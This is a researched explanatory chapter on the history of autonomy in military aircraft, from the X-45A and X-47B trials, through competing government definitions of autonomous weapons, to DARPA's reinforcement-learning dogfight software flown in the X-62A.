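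### How the X-45A followed a route

In 1999, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, chose Boeing to build two X-45As and a control station. The first X-45A, a stealthy jet about eight metres long, flew in May 2002.

Wise (2004), in *J-UCAS Multi-ship Coordinated Flight Testing at Edwards*, a Boeing briefing, sets out how the aircraft steered. Planners linked each waypoint to the one after it, with a separate link for each of four contingency levels: normal flight, what appears to be loss of communications, return to base, and emergency. An invented extract from such a plan might look like this:

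| Waypoint just reached | Next if normal | Next if communications are lost | Next if returning to base | Next in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 40 | 60 |
| 11 | 12 | 12 | 40 | 60 |
| 12 | 13 | 41 | 41 | 61 |

Suppose the link fails as the jet approaches waypoint 10. The contingency level changes, but the jet still flies through waypoints 10, 11 and 12, because the planners set the same route up to waypoint 12 with or without the link. It then turns towards waypoint 41 and home. The operator has to reset the contingency level to put the jet back on its normal route, but can also send it directly to a different waypoint.

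Wise called this an "autonomous mission execution capability". A plan with 80 waypoints would have at most 320 links, few enough for testers to check every one.

The same method extended to two aircraft. The software moved an imaginary lead aircraft along the stored route, and each real jet held a set distance from it. If the jets came too close, they changed speed to restore a safe gap, even if that took them out of position. On one test route, the first jet left the formation on the operator's command. The second left automatically because engineers had simulated a failure of the radio link between the two jets.

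Operators could also hand control of the aircraft to one another. Davis, in *‘Line of Sight’ test brings out tactical side of X-45A*, describes a test in which one pilot passed both jets to another, who managed them in the threat area and directed one to take radar images. During an earlier flight, operators had transferred control to a station nearly 900 miles away and back.

According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), the programme required the aircraft to operate completely autonomously from take-off to landing, but humans would take part in targeting, weapons delivery and damage assessment. Even with that restriction, the Air Force and DARPA rated "adaptive, autonomous operations" as high risk, which they defined as a less than 30 per cent chance that the first operational aircraft would have the desired capability.

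### Threats that appeared during the flight

The Air Force wanted two forms of the mission against air defences. In the pre-emptive form, the aircraft attacked fixed sites that planners already knew about. In the reactive form, it had to find and attack mobile sites, with much less time to respond. The two kinds of site correspond closely to the fixed and truck-mounted radars in the earlier example. When the Pentagon brought forward the first deliveries in 2002, it postponed the reactive mission to a later version because that was the most demanding part.

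Boeing nevertheless tested some of the necessary software on the X-45A. *Boeing X-45As Reach 50th Flight with First Simulated Combat Mission* (2005) describes a flight on 4 February 2005 in which two jets patrolled about 25 miles apart and faced two simulated ground threats. When the first threat appeared, the software compared the jets' positions, weapons and fuel and chose which jet would attack. That jet changed course, and the operator allowed it to strike a simulated radar. The other jet later destroyed the second target, also in simulation.

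Accounts of this flight differ on how the jets learned of the threats. Boeing wrote that the selection began once the aircraft had been "alerted", which suggests that the information may have come from outside. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *February 4, 2005* (2021) reports that the jets identified the threats autonomously. Detecting an unknown radar is harder than choosing which of two jets should attack a radar at a known position, so Boeing's account supports a weaker claim about autonomy.

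In June, Boeing (2005) announced a further step, after a flight by a single X-45A. While the jet was flying to a priority target, the testers activated several simulated missile sites. The software created a new flight plan that kept the jet outside the missiles' lethal range, and the jet then made a simulated attack on its target. The operator managed the flight throughout.

*Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes a two-aircraft mission that year, which began with a pre-planned attack on simulated missile sites. When a site appeared that was not in the plan, the software steered the jets clear of it and chose the better-placed one to attack it. The operator checked the resulting plan before the attack went ahead.

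This was already a limited form of replanning. The software calculated the new route in flight, which would put the X-45A at about level 4 of the Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels for that function. It also assigned a new task to one of the jets, although it had only two to choose from. In the terms used earlier, the operator was on the loop for the route but in the loop for the strike, because the decision to attack stayed with the operator.

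The results do not show how well the software would have performed in a war, because the missile sites were simulated and the jets faced no real jamming or gunfire. Boeing was also promoting a larger successor, the X-45C, when it announced the results, and in its June announcement it did not describe the planning method or report how many times the software had failed in similar situations. Still, the achievement fits the 2000 review well, since the committee had called safe route calculation mature and considered target recognition much harder. These tests largely left out target recognition.

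### The X-47B and its broken-off landing

Northrop Grumman built the X-47B, a larger tailless jet, to show that an uncrewed aircraft could operate from a carrier. Its operator gave instructions by mouse click instead of flying it with a stick. In HRANA's *Tests will put unmanned carrier jet alongside F/A-18s*, a Navy programme manager describes the jet as following pre-programmed routines, with the operator acting partly as a "mission manager".

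The routines depended on precise automatic control. Satellite navigation equipment on the ship and the aircraft defined a path down to the deck. Nextgov's *Autonomous drone poses no technology challenges for Navy, official says* (2012) reported that the jet had stayed within inches of its programmed path on a flight from a base on land. Such control is difficult, but it did not require the jet to choose where to go.

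Aircraft, vehicles and people move around the deck constantly, and the Navy manager said that it was very hard to program the jet's movements there in advance. The Navy therefore relied on a crew member rather than planning software. That person followed the usual hand signals and steered the jet with a control unit strapped to their arm.

On 10 July 2013, the X-47B landed twice on the USS *George H.W. Bush*. On a third approach, about four miles behind the ship, one of its three navigation computers produced a result that didn't match the other two. The jet broke off the landing without any human command, flew past the carrier and reported the problem. Its controllers then sent it to an airfield on land.

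Breaking Defense reported that the jet had "made its own decision". The programme manager, Captain Jaime Engdahl, described the event more exactly in UAS Vision's *X-47B Self-Aborted Planned Third Landing Due to Sub-System Anomaly*, attributing the abort to "already pre-planned logic" and adding that the operator had followed the procedures in the test plan. With three computers working, if one disagrees with the other two, it is probably wrong. With one out of action, a vote can't identify the faulty computer if the remaining two later disagree. An early abort is therefore a sensible rule, especially on a test flight close to a crowded deck.

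Several of the X-47B's responses to trouble had the same structure of a condition and a prepared action:

| Condition | Prepared action |
|---|---|
| The deck crew sends an abort signal | Break off the landing |
| The tail hook misses the cables on the deck | Keep flying and go around |
| One navigation computer disagrees with the others | Break off the landing |
| All three radio links fail | Try to return to base |

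The programme was cautious about testing the jet's fallback for a lost link. Before a series of flights near the jet's Maryland base, Engdahl told LexLeader, a local news site, that the team would not deliberately break contact in the air. Those flights therefore could not show how well the fallback worked, although jamming makes it one of the most important in a war.

FlightGlobal's *US Navy details X-47B navigation system malfunction* reports that the jet could land with only one working navigation computer. It aborted the landing because programmers had written a rule against continuing, which produced the same decision every time. An aircraft built for mission performance might have compared the risk of landing with two computers against the risk of diverting, taking account of fuel and weather, and decided differently on another day.

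The abort was independent in that no human ordered it, but it was part of a plan that people had prepared. The X-45A's new route around the missile sites is better evidence of an aircraft making its own plan.

The trials were fairly successful overall. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* reported that by August 2013 the programme had made 16 precision approaches: nine touch-and-go landings, five planned aborted landings, and the two full landings. A fault in test instruments cut short an attempt on 15 July, so the programme missed its goal of three full landings in that period. USNI News' *Navy Restarts X-47B Carrier Testing* (2013) reported at least two more that November, on the USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. The trials tested carrier operations, not combat. Popular Science's *What The X-47B Reveals About The Future Of Autonomous Flight* noted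 that the weapons bays had carried only ballast and sensors.

European companies flew two stealthy demonstrators in the same years. The nEUROn, a six-country project led by the French company Dassault, first flew in December 2012, and Britain's Taranis, from BAE Systems, followed in August 2013. The nEUROn dropped an inert bomb on a Swedish test range in 2015. A first flight or a bomb drop shows that the airframe, flight controls and weapons bay work, but little about whether an aircraft can change its own plan.

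### Why these designs stalled

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft should be uncrewed by 2010. Neither the X-45 nor the X-47B entered service. Changing requirements caused much of the trouble. The original plan for the X-45 allowed until 2007 to develop the technology before starting on a product. By late 2002 the start date had moved three years earlier, and the Air Force had added requirements for electronic jamming and longer range. The longer range meant that the wings had to hold fuel, which ruled out an idea for saving money by storing the aircraft in crates for up to ten years with the wings detached.

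The Pentagon then merged the Air Force and Navy efforts into a joint programme, J-UCAS, which allowed more time and planned for larger aircraft. In December 2004 the Pentagon cut $1.1 billion from the programme's planned funding and moved its leadership from DARPA to the Air Force, adding about 19 months to the schedule. Early in 2006 it ended the joint programme. "We start joint, but we never carry it across the goal line," an admiral remarked in *Who Killed the Killer Drone* (2006). The Navy was to develop a carrier aircraft, and the Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber.

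Defense Industry Daily's *Ride on the Ray* says the Air Force withdrew because the aircraft's range was too short for the Pacific and the expected saving over crewed fighters had shrunk from 50 per cent to about 10. Better planning software would not have solved either problem. Immature autonomy had earlier led the Pentagon to postpone the mission against mobile targets, but range, cost and the services' differing priorities explain the cancellation better. The 2000 review had warned ONR that people who allocate defence money rarely look 20 years ahead and want results much sooner.

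UCLASS, the Navy project that was to follow the X-47B, was less ambitious about combat than J-UCAS. J-UCAS had aimed at a lasting combat presence deep in defended enemy territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements*. UCLASS put more weight on long surveillance flights, with only a "limited strike capability". In 2013 the Navy hoped to have a squadron at sea by 2019. According to GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System*, the programme halted in January 2016, and the Navy restructured it into the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that refuels other aircraft.

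## How defence doctrines defined autonomy, 2011 to 2025

Defence ministries need a more settled vocabulary than the journalists and engineers who described the X-47B's broken-off landing in different terms, because policies and legal duties depend on which weapons count as autonomous. Yet the ministries' definitions have differed since 2011. Some are based on who chooses the target, some on whether the machine understands its orders, and some on whether it makes its own plan.

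### The American test: who selects the target

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, reissued it in 2023 and revised it in 2026. The 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 wording was almost the same. Neither definition mentions planning, learning or artificial intelligence.

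Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. In the terms used earlier, the operator is on the loop. These weapons still count as autonomous because they can fire without anyone's approval.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

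Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon ordered to destroy the four tanks on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because it picks the individual tanks itself.

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the crew chose when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into an area without knowing of a particular target there, the missile would be selecting one itself. The missile's category therefore depends partly on how people intend to use it and can't be determined by inspecting the missile alone.

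Many autonomous weapons need special approval from senior officials, whereas semi-autonomous ones do not. The directive excludes unarmed aircraft, so it does not cover a reconnaissance drone that replans its whole mission. It also excludes mines, even though they attack whatever sets them off.

### The British test: understanding intent

Britain's definition dates from Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 (2011), which introduced new terms when little doctrine on uncrewed aircraft existed. The Ministry of Defence replaced the note in August 2017 with Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which kept the definition. Under this definition, an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to bring about a desired state. It can choose among several courses of action without depending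 on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

An automated system follows a predefined set of rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its output.

British diplomats described an even more demanding standard in 2016, at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They said a fully autonomous weapon would have to understand what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why", and would not "merely follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters" (quoted in Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

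In the radar example, suppose commanders want the fixed radar destroyed so that bombers can pass at dawn, but the bombers turn back. A machine that understood the purpose of its mission might recognise that the attack had become pointless. The mission-performing jet would carry on, because destroying the radar still scores 100 points on its scale of values.

The ministry used the definition to support a pledge. According to the 2017 doctrine, fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and might never exist, and Britain had no intention of developing them. Britain would improve its forces through "increasing automation, not autonomy". One example was an aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack.

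The difference between the British and American approaches is clearest with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles. In its automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, as Watts explained in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023. British doctrine classed Phalanx as automated and stressed that a person always sets the limits of such modes. Under the American definition, it is an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets, and it counts as operator-supervised if the crew can stop it in time.

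The doctrine warned staff that manufacturers often call a system autonomous when British forces would consider it automated. It was less clear about how to classify complicated machines that follow rules. Another passage suggested that predictability probably falls as missions and surroundings become more complex, so a planning program could be too unpredictable to count as automated and still lack the understanding required of an autonomous system.

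### Britain drops its definition

A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence objected to the British definition in 2018. Airforce Technology reported that the committee wanted Britain to use the same definition as the rest of the world, or a similar one. The committee warned that Britain could otherwise find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published an artificial intelligence strategy and a new policy on autonomous weapons. The policy no longer referred to understanding intent, and it ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Moyes (2022), responding for British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, welcomed the end of the old wording but objected that the new phrase "could mean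 almost anything", because the ministry had not explained how to assess it.

Watts pointed out that British air power doctrine, updated in November 2022, still disclaimed any intention of developing armed autonomous aircraft. Because the old definition of autonomy no longer applied, readers could not tell what this pledge excluded. Britain had also ordered the Switchblade 300, a small loitering weapon. The manufacturer says an operator must approve each strike, but company officials had claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Watts wanted the ministry to clarify the pledge and adopt a definition in line with the American one.

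A second Lords committee, on artificial intelligence in weapons, took up the question in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of its December report. It found it surprising that Britain had no operational definition. The ministry had told the committee that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and might hinder international discussions. The committee thought that it could write one that would last, and proposed two categories:

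- A **fully autonomous** weapon system can, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force, and needs no more input from an operator.
- A **partially autonomous** weapon system has some decision-making autonomy in critical functions, such as identifying or engaging targets.

The government rejected the proposal in February 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gives a political reason and a technical one. The political reason is that people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. The government considered this a threat to British defence interests, particularly during Russia's war in Ukraine. This objection would apply to any definition, however well written.

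The technical reason is that the committee's definitions describe what a system could do but leave out the controls on it. A ban might therefore cover a weapon that its users never allow to act autonomously. The mission-performing jet, for example, may be able to attack the truck-mounted radar even though its limits forbid this. Careful wording can avoid much of this problem. The American directive already defines semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to engage.

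In a Lords debate that April, a speaker argued that the government's refusal to give a definition allowed it to say that Britain neither had nor intended to develop fully autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

### A middle tier from a NATO air power centre

Officers at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) had also argued for a strict definition of autonomy. In *Machines Do Not Think!*, Haider (2012) argued that a system bound to a set of rules is only automated, however complex it is. His example was a car's navigation system, which finds a new route around a traffic jam. It meets technical definitions of autonomy, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous. Haider worried that the public understands the word in its philosophical sense of self-rule, and so imagines the killing machines of the *Terminator*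 films.

Calling everything automated left no term for machines that adapt. Haider and Catarrasi (2016), in *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, therefore proposed an "autonomic" tier between automated and autonomous. They took the word from a 2001 IBM project on self-managing computers, which had borrowed it from the autonomic nervous system, the part that runs the body largely unconsciously. NATO had no agreed definition of autonomy at the time, and the paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO policy.

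| Tier | What people fix in advance | What the machine does | What people can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | The sequence of actions | Follows the sequence | The whole task |
| Autonomic | The goal and the available actions | Chooses which actions to use, and when | Each action, but not the order or timing |
| Autonomous | Nothing binding | Forms its own will and goes beyond its programming | Very little |

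The autonomic tier is close to performing a mission. A jet that performs a mission has a goal and a fixed set of basic actions, such as turning, climbing and releasing a weapon, and its software combines those actions into a plan that nobody wrote.

Haider and Catarrasi argued that such machines only seem unpredictable. Their example is a small drone searching collapsed buildings for survivors. It would do the same thing every time if the building and sensor readings were the same, but every real building is different. The argument holds for software with fixed rules, but not for planners that sample options at random, which can choose differently in identical conditions.

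The paper is inconsistent about its top tier. Its discussion requires consciousness and says machines are unlikely ever to achieve autonomy in the philosophical sense. Its recommended wording is much less strict, and the mission-performing jet arguably meets it: an autonomous system "independently decides its own courses of action to achieve its given objective".

### The Red Cross and Chinese definitions

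The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, adopted a test similar to the American one in 2016. Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce its definition, under which an autonomous weapon is any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions". These functions are selecting targets (including searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them. The definition does not depend on how the weapon navigates. The organisation deliberately included some existing weapons so that governments could examine what makes them acceptable and which new weapons might raise concerns.

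China took almost the opposite approach in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks. It listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

1. They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

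If a weapon must have all five characteristics, a manufacturer could take it out of the category by adding an off switch. The fourth characteristic also describes a weapon that would already break the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish between military targets and civilians. A ban on this category would therefore prohibit very little that armed forces might want to build. In 2011, the Chinese military had used a far broader description that covered any weapon that uses artificial intelligence to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

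### Definitions that turn on planning

By 2024 the Royal Air Force (RAF) was using a different test, set out in the lexicon annexed to its *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*. The lexicon takes its main terms from those NATO had agreed. It defines an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to give a predictable outcome. An autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", based on what it knows and its changing awareness of the situation, and its course of action may be unpredictable.

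This definition does not require an understanding of intent. The lexicon also describes autonomy as operating within programmed parameters, which contradicts Haider's view that a machine bound by rules cannot be autonomous.

Three grades of autonomy from a 2019 Ministry of Defence taxonomy accompany the NATO terms. Under conditional autonomy, an operator selects the actions and supervises the system as it performs them. A highly autonomous system makes its own decisions in conditions that an operator has specified. A fully autonomous system does so "in all conditions, without human supervision". The jet that performs a mission would be highly autonomous. Hardly any machine could work in all conditions, so the top grade still sets a high standard.

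The RAF thus had a definition of an autonomous system, while the government declined to define an autonomous weapon. The strategy includes attack among the possible uses of its "autonomous collaborative platforms". By the RAF's lexicon, an armed platform of this kind would be an armed autonomous aircraft, which the 2022 air power doctrine had disclaimed.

In Australia, Joyce urged the air force in December 2025 to adopt terms from a 2023 paper by the Australian Association for Uncrewed Systems. This was an officer's recommendation and did not make the terms official doctrine. The terms distinguish remote control, automation and autonomy. They define an autonomous aircraft as one that can plan and carry out actions to achieve a goal without direct human involvement. Joyce calls this "a much higher bar" than automation and considers most of today's uncrewed aircraft highly automated. The definition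 is still less demanding than Britain's old one because it does not require an aircraft to understand why its commander wants something done.

Australian officers also use "semi-autonomous", but they use it to describe how an aircraft flies, whereas the American directive uses it for a weapon whose targets an operator has selected. The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* quotes Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the air force's head of capability, as saying that the uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat can "move autonomously under control" and adding, "We would call it semi-autonomous".

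### The radar example under eight definitions

The table applies these definitions to the two jets from the radar example and to the Harpy. Both jets may attack only the fixed radar that commanders approved, and their link is down. The Harpy, the loitering weapon that hunts enemy radars, needs no link to an operator. But it stays within a set area and time limit, as Enemark notes in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*.

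| Definition | Plan-executing jet | Mission-performing jet | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Red Cross, 2016 | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon | Autonomous |
| Lords committee, 2023 | Partially autonomous at most | Partially autonomous at most | Fully autonomous |
| British doctrine, 2017 | Automated | Probably automated | Automated |
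| China, 2018 | Outside the category | Outside the category | Outside the category |
| Haider and Catarrasi, 2016 | Automated | Autonomic | Automated |
| NATO terms in the RAF lexicon, 2024 | Automated | Autonomous | Automated |
| Australian terms, 2025 | Automated | Autonomous | Automated |

The American, Red Cross and Lords definitions put the two jets in the same category and the Harpy, which has the simplest software of the three, in a different one. The NATO and Australian terms separate the jet that replans from the other two aircraft. None of the three is autonomous under the British doctrine or the Chinese criteria. The American entries for the jets are based on the assumption that a commander's choice of target before take-off counts as a choice by an operator.

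Small changes to the example can alter the American result. If commanders let the mission-performing jet attack any mobile radar it finds, it becomes an autonomous weapon, although its planning software is the same. The plan-executing jet also becomes one if planners add a row to its table that tells it to fire at any radar of a certain type within range. It would then choose its own targets without making a plan.

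### Arguments over the high bar

The argument for a strict definition of autonomy is that it keeps attention on machines that would make decisions in place of people. A definition broad enough to cover a gun from the 1980s mixes those machines with weapons that armed forces already know how to manage. British doctrine argued that when incoming fire leaves no time for a human to respond, a weapon like Phalanx can make it easier to demonstrate legal compliance. Haider also argued that calling a machine autonomous, in the philosopher Immanuel Kant's sense, implies that it is responsible for its own decisions. Israel's delegate took a similar position in 2018, saying that people always make the decisions and that nobody should describe weapons as "deciding" anything.

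Critics reply that the high threshold exempts the weapons that matter now. Moyes wrote that Britain's "sci-fi-esque" wording drew attention away from weapons close to production. The campaign group Article 36, whose argument Taddeo and Blanchard quote, warned that a promise not to build such futuristic machines could look progressive without limiting anything that Britain was likely to develop. Enemark objects to the focus on full autonomy because designers can hand over one function after another until human control is too weak, without any weapon becoming fully autonomous.

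The critics can point to existing weapons. Enemark notes that the Harpy apparently cannot always call off its attack if people come near the radar. Watts cites research suggesting that operators of air-defence systems have sometimes lost track of how those systems make targeting decisions, as the operators' role shrank to passive supervision. British doctrine would have classed all of these systems as automated. The danger comes from what the weapon does without a person, and a weapon with better understanding might even be less dangerous.

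The American test is therefore the more useful one for rules about the use of force, but it has weaknesses too. Watts considers its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" ambiguous and possibly elastic. The test also barely covers replanning. Suppose the mission-performing jet reaches the approved radar two hours late, when a civilian convoy is passing. A person selected the target, so the jet remains semi-autonomous, but the attack is no longer the one that person had in mind. The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to complete attacks within a time and area that match their commanders' intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from an operator, and a jet without a radio link could only stop.

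### Taddeo and Blanchard's comparison

Taddeo and Blanchard compared 12 definitions of autonomous weapons from governments and international organisations, most dating from 2012 to 2020. The definitions combined four recurring features in very different ways: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the weapon's purpose. France described lethal autonomous weapons as future machines with no link to the chain of command, which might choose targets by criteria that nobody had programmed. The Netherlands included weapons that attack targets matching criteria set by people, if nobody can stop the attack after launch.

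Taddeo and Blanchard think the British and French definitions describe machines too far in the future to be useful in regulation, though they accept that defining future weapons early may help rules keep ahead of technology. They find NATO's definition too general, because "desired goals" could refer to anything from a political aim to a single machine's task. Britain adopted NATO's wording but kept its own, which left it with two incompatible standards.

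They also object to treating autonomy as the absence of human control, because a weapon may be able to operate without help while people still supervise it and can stop it. The American category of operator-supervised weapons makes this distinction, but the French definition does not.

Their own definition draws on the computer science concepts of internal states and transition rules. A state is the machine's configuration at a given moment, and a transition rule determines how it moves from one state to another. In the plan-executing jet, "link working" and "link lost" are two states, and the two-minute timer is part of the rule that connects them. A machine meets their minimum standard for autonomy if it can change its own state in pursuit of a goal without direct intervention by another agent. If software learned from experience to wait three minutes instead of two, it would have changed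 the rule itself. They call the ability to change rules in this way adaptability, which an autonomous weapon may have but does not need.

To count as an autonomous weapon, such a machine must also be meant to use physical force and be able to "identify, select or attack" its target without another agent's intervention. The word "or" makes this definition much broader than the American one, which requires a weapon both to select and to engage targets. The plan-executing jet would qualify if it attacked the fixed radar by itself, and many homing missiles probably would too. Taddeo and Blanchard call their definition value-neutral because it does not imply that the weapons it covers are wrong. If a treaty adopted it, the choice between "or" and "and" would determine whether the rules applied to a large part of existing arsenals.

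Their point about learning is more persuasive. Only the French and Chinese definitions mention it. The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires states to check that a new weapon is lawful, which depends on foreseeing its effects. A weapon that keeps learning after the check is no longer quite the one the lawyers examined. The American directive can require a new review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially, but its categories do not distinguish weapons that learn from those with fixed software.

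## Air-combat software that learned its tactics, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, DARPA began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to train software to fight other aircraft. The software learned its manoeuvres by practising in simulation before it flew, and nobody scripted them. ACE's test problem was the dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to get behind the other.

### Reinforcement learning in a dogfight

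Programmers can write rules for a dogfight, but the rules cover only some of the situations that arise. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe a scripted opponent that they compare to a novice pilot. It recognised the state of the fight and chose a prepared response. For example, if an enemy closed in from behind, it slowed sharply so that the enemy would overshoot.

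Their best opponent used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. At each step the software receives a description of the situation (the state), does something (the action) and gets a number that reflects how well the fight is going (the reward). Over many simulated fights it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to collect more reward.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at the manufacturer Lockheed Martin applied reinforcement learning to a simulated F-16 fighter. The software's inputs included the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. It chose settings for the throttle and control surfaces 50 times per simulated second.

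The simulation scored damage whenever an aircraft held its opponent within a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

which gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000 feet. An untrained program almost never points its nose that precisely, so it might never receive a reward to learn from. The team therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for dangerous ones. This technique is known as reward shaping.

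One penalty concerned altitude, because an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight. At height h, the penalty was

4 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1,300)/20))].

The penalty is about 0.03 at 1,400 feet, but it rises to 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet. This gave the software a strong incentive to pull up before it reached the limit, although nobody told it how. DeMay and colleagues caution that such hints can encourage behaviour the designers did not intend. They can also keep the software from finding the best tactics, because the designers have already supplied part of the answer.

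Training then searches for the policy π with the highest expected total of

r + αH(π),

added up over all the steps of a fight. Here r is the reward at each step, H(π) measures how varied the policy's choices are, and α sets how much variety counts. The second term keeps the software trying alternatives instead of settling early on a mediocre trick.

The software also needs suitable opponents. Lockheed Martin's software first fought easy scripted ones. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the software, and matched it most often against those it struggled to beat.

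Unlike the planner in the radar example, a learned policy converts each new state directly into a command, because most of the comparison of options happened during training. It is a little like the plan-executing jet's lookup table, but it covers a continuous range of situations and nobody wrote the entries, so testers cannot check it row by row.

### A policy that selects among skills

Lockheed Martin's software had two layers. The lower layer held three separately trained policies, each able to fight a whole battle in its own style:

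| Skill | What its training rewarded |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent, where it could do little to escape |
| Aggressive shooter | Hits from any direction, above all at close range |
| Conservative shooter | Hits from any direction, equally at all distances |

The upper layer, the selector, was another learned policy, which picked one of the three skills ten times a second. Each skill took up to a month to train, and the selector up to a week. In the team's evaluations, the selector did at least as well against every opponent as the best single skill, and often much better. The version the team entered in DARPA's competition fought the first version 100 times, winning 64 fights, losing 15 and drawing 21.

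Programmers did not specify when to switch from one skill to another. This makes the design more autonomous than an aircraft that chooses among stored plans, because the skills themselves also respond to the opponent's actions. But people chose the three styles and the rewards used to train them.

The team also found that such software can be sensitive to the hardware it runs on. Identical networks on different types of graphics processor produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. These differences recurred 50 times a second and sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Military buyers therefore have a reason to test learned software on the same hardware that the aircraft will carry.

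### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before ACE put any learned combat software in an aircraft, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn close-range combat at all. Eight teams, from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, each had less than a year to prepare. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and ran the final online from 18 to 20 August 2020.

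Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its software then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality headset, and won 5–0. The software won most of the fights quickly, with very accurate gun attacks when the two aircraft first met. The pilot survived the early passes only in the fifth, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight. Lockheed Martin's software also won 5–0 against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course.

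The simulation gave the software several advantages:

- It received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without sensor errors. The pilot's headset displayed information meant to match, but a person has to read a display while flying.
- It did not have to hit anything with a bullet. Holding the opponent in the cone at the right distance was enough to cause damage.
- It had nothing to lose in a near-collision, so flying straight at the other aircraft was a cheap tactic.

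DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme manager, who said that the software had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment", which is a fair description. Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, but the margin leaves little doubt that the software was better at this game. The fights did not show how much of its skill would carry over to a real aircraft.

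### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA tested the software in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School had modified so that experimental software could fly it. The agency had planned to start with small drones but skipped that stage. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four teams' software flew the jet in December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The teams met no major problems, though the jet did not behave exactly as it had in simulation.

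The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Over those flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so engineers had to add basic structural limits before the software flew.

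In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test. The software began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, probably their combined closing speed.

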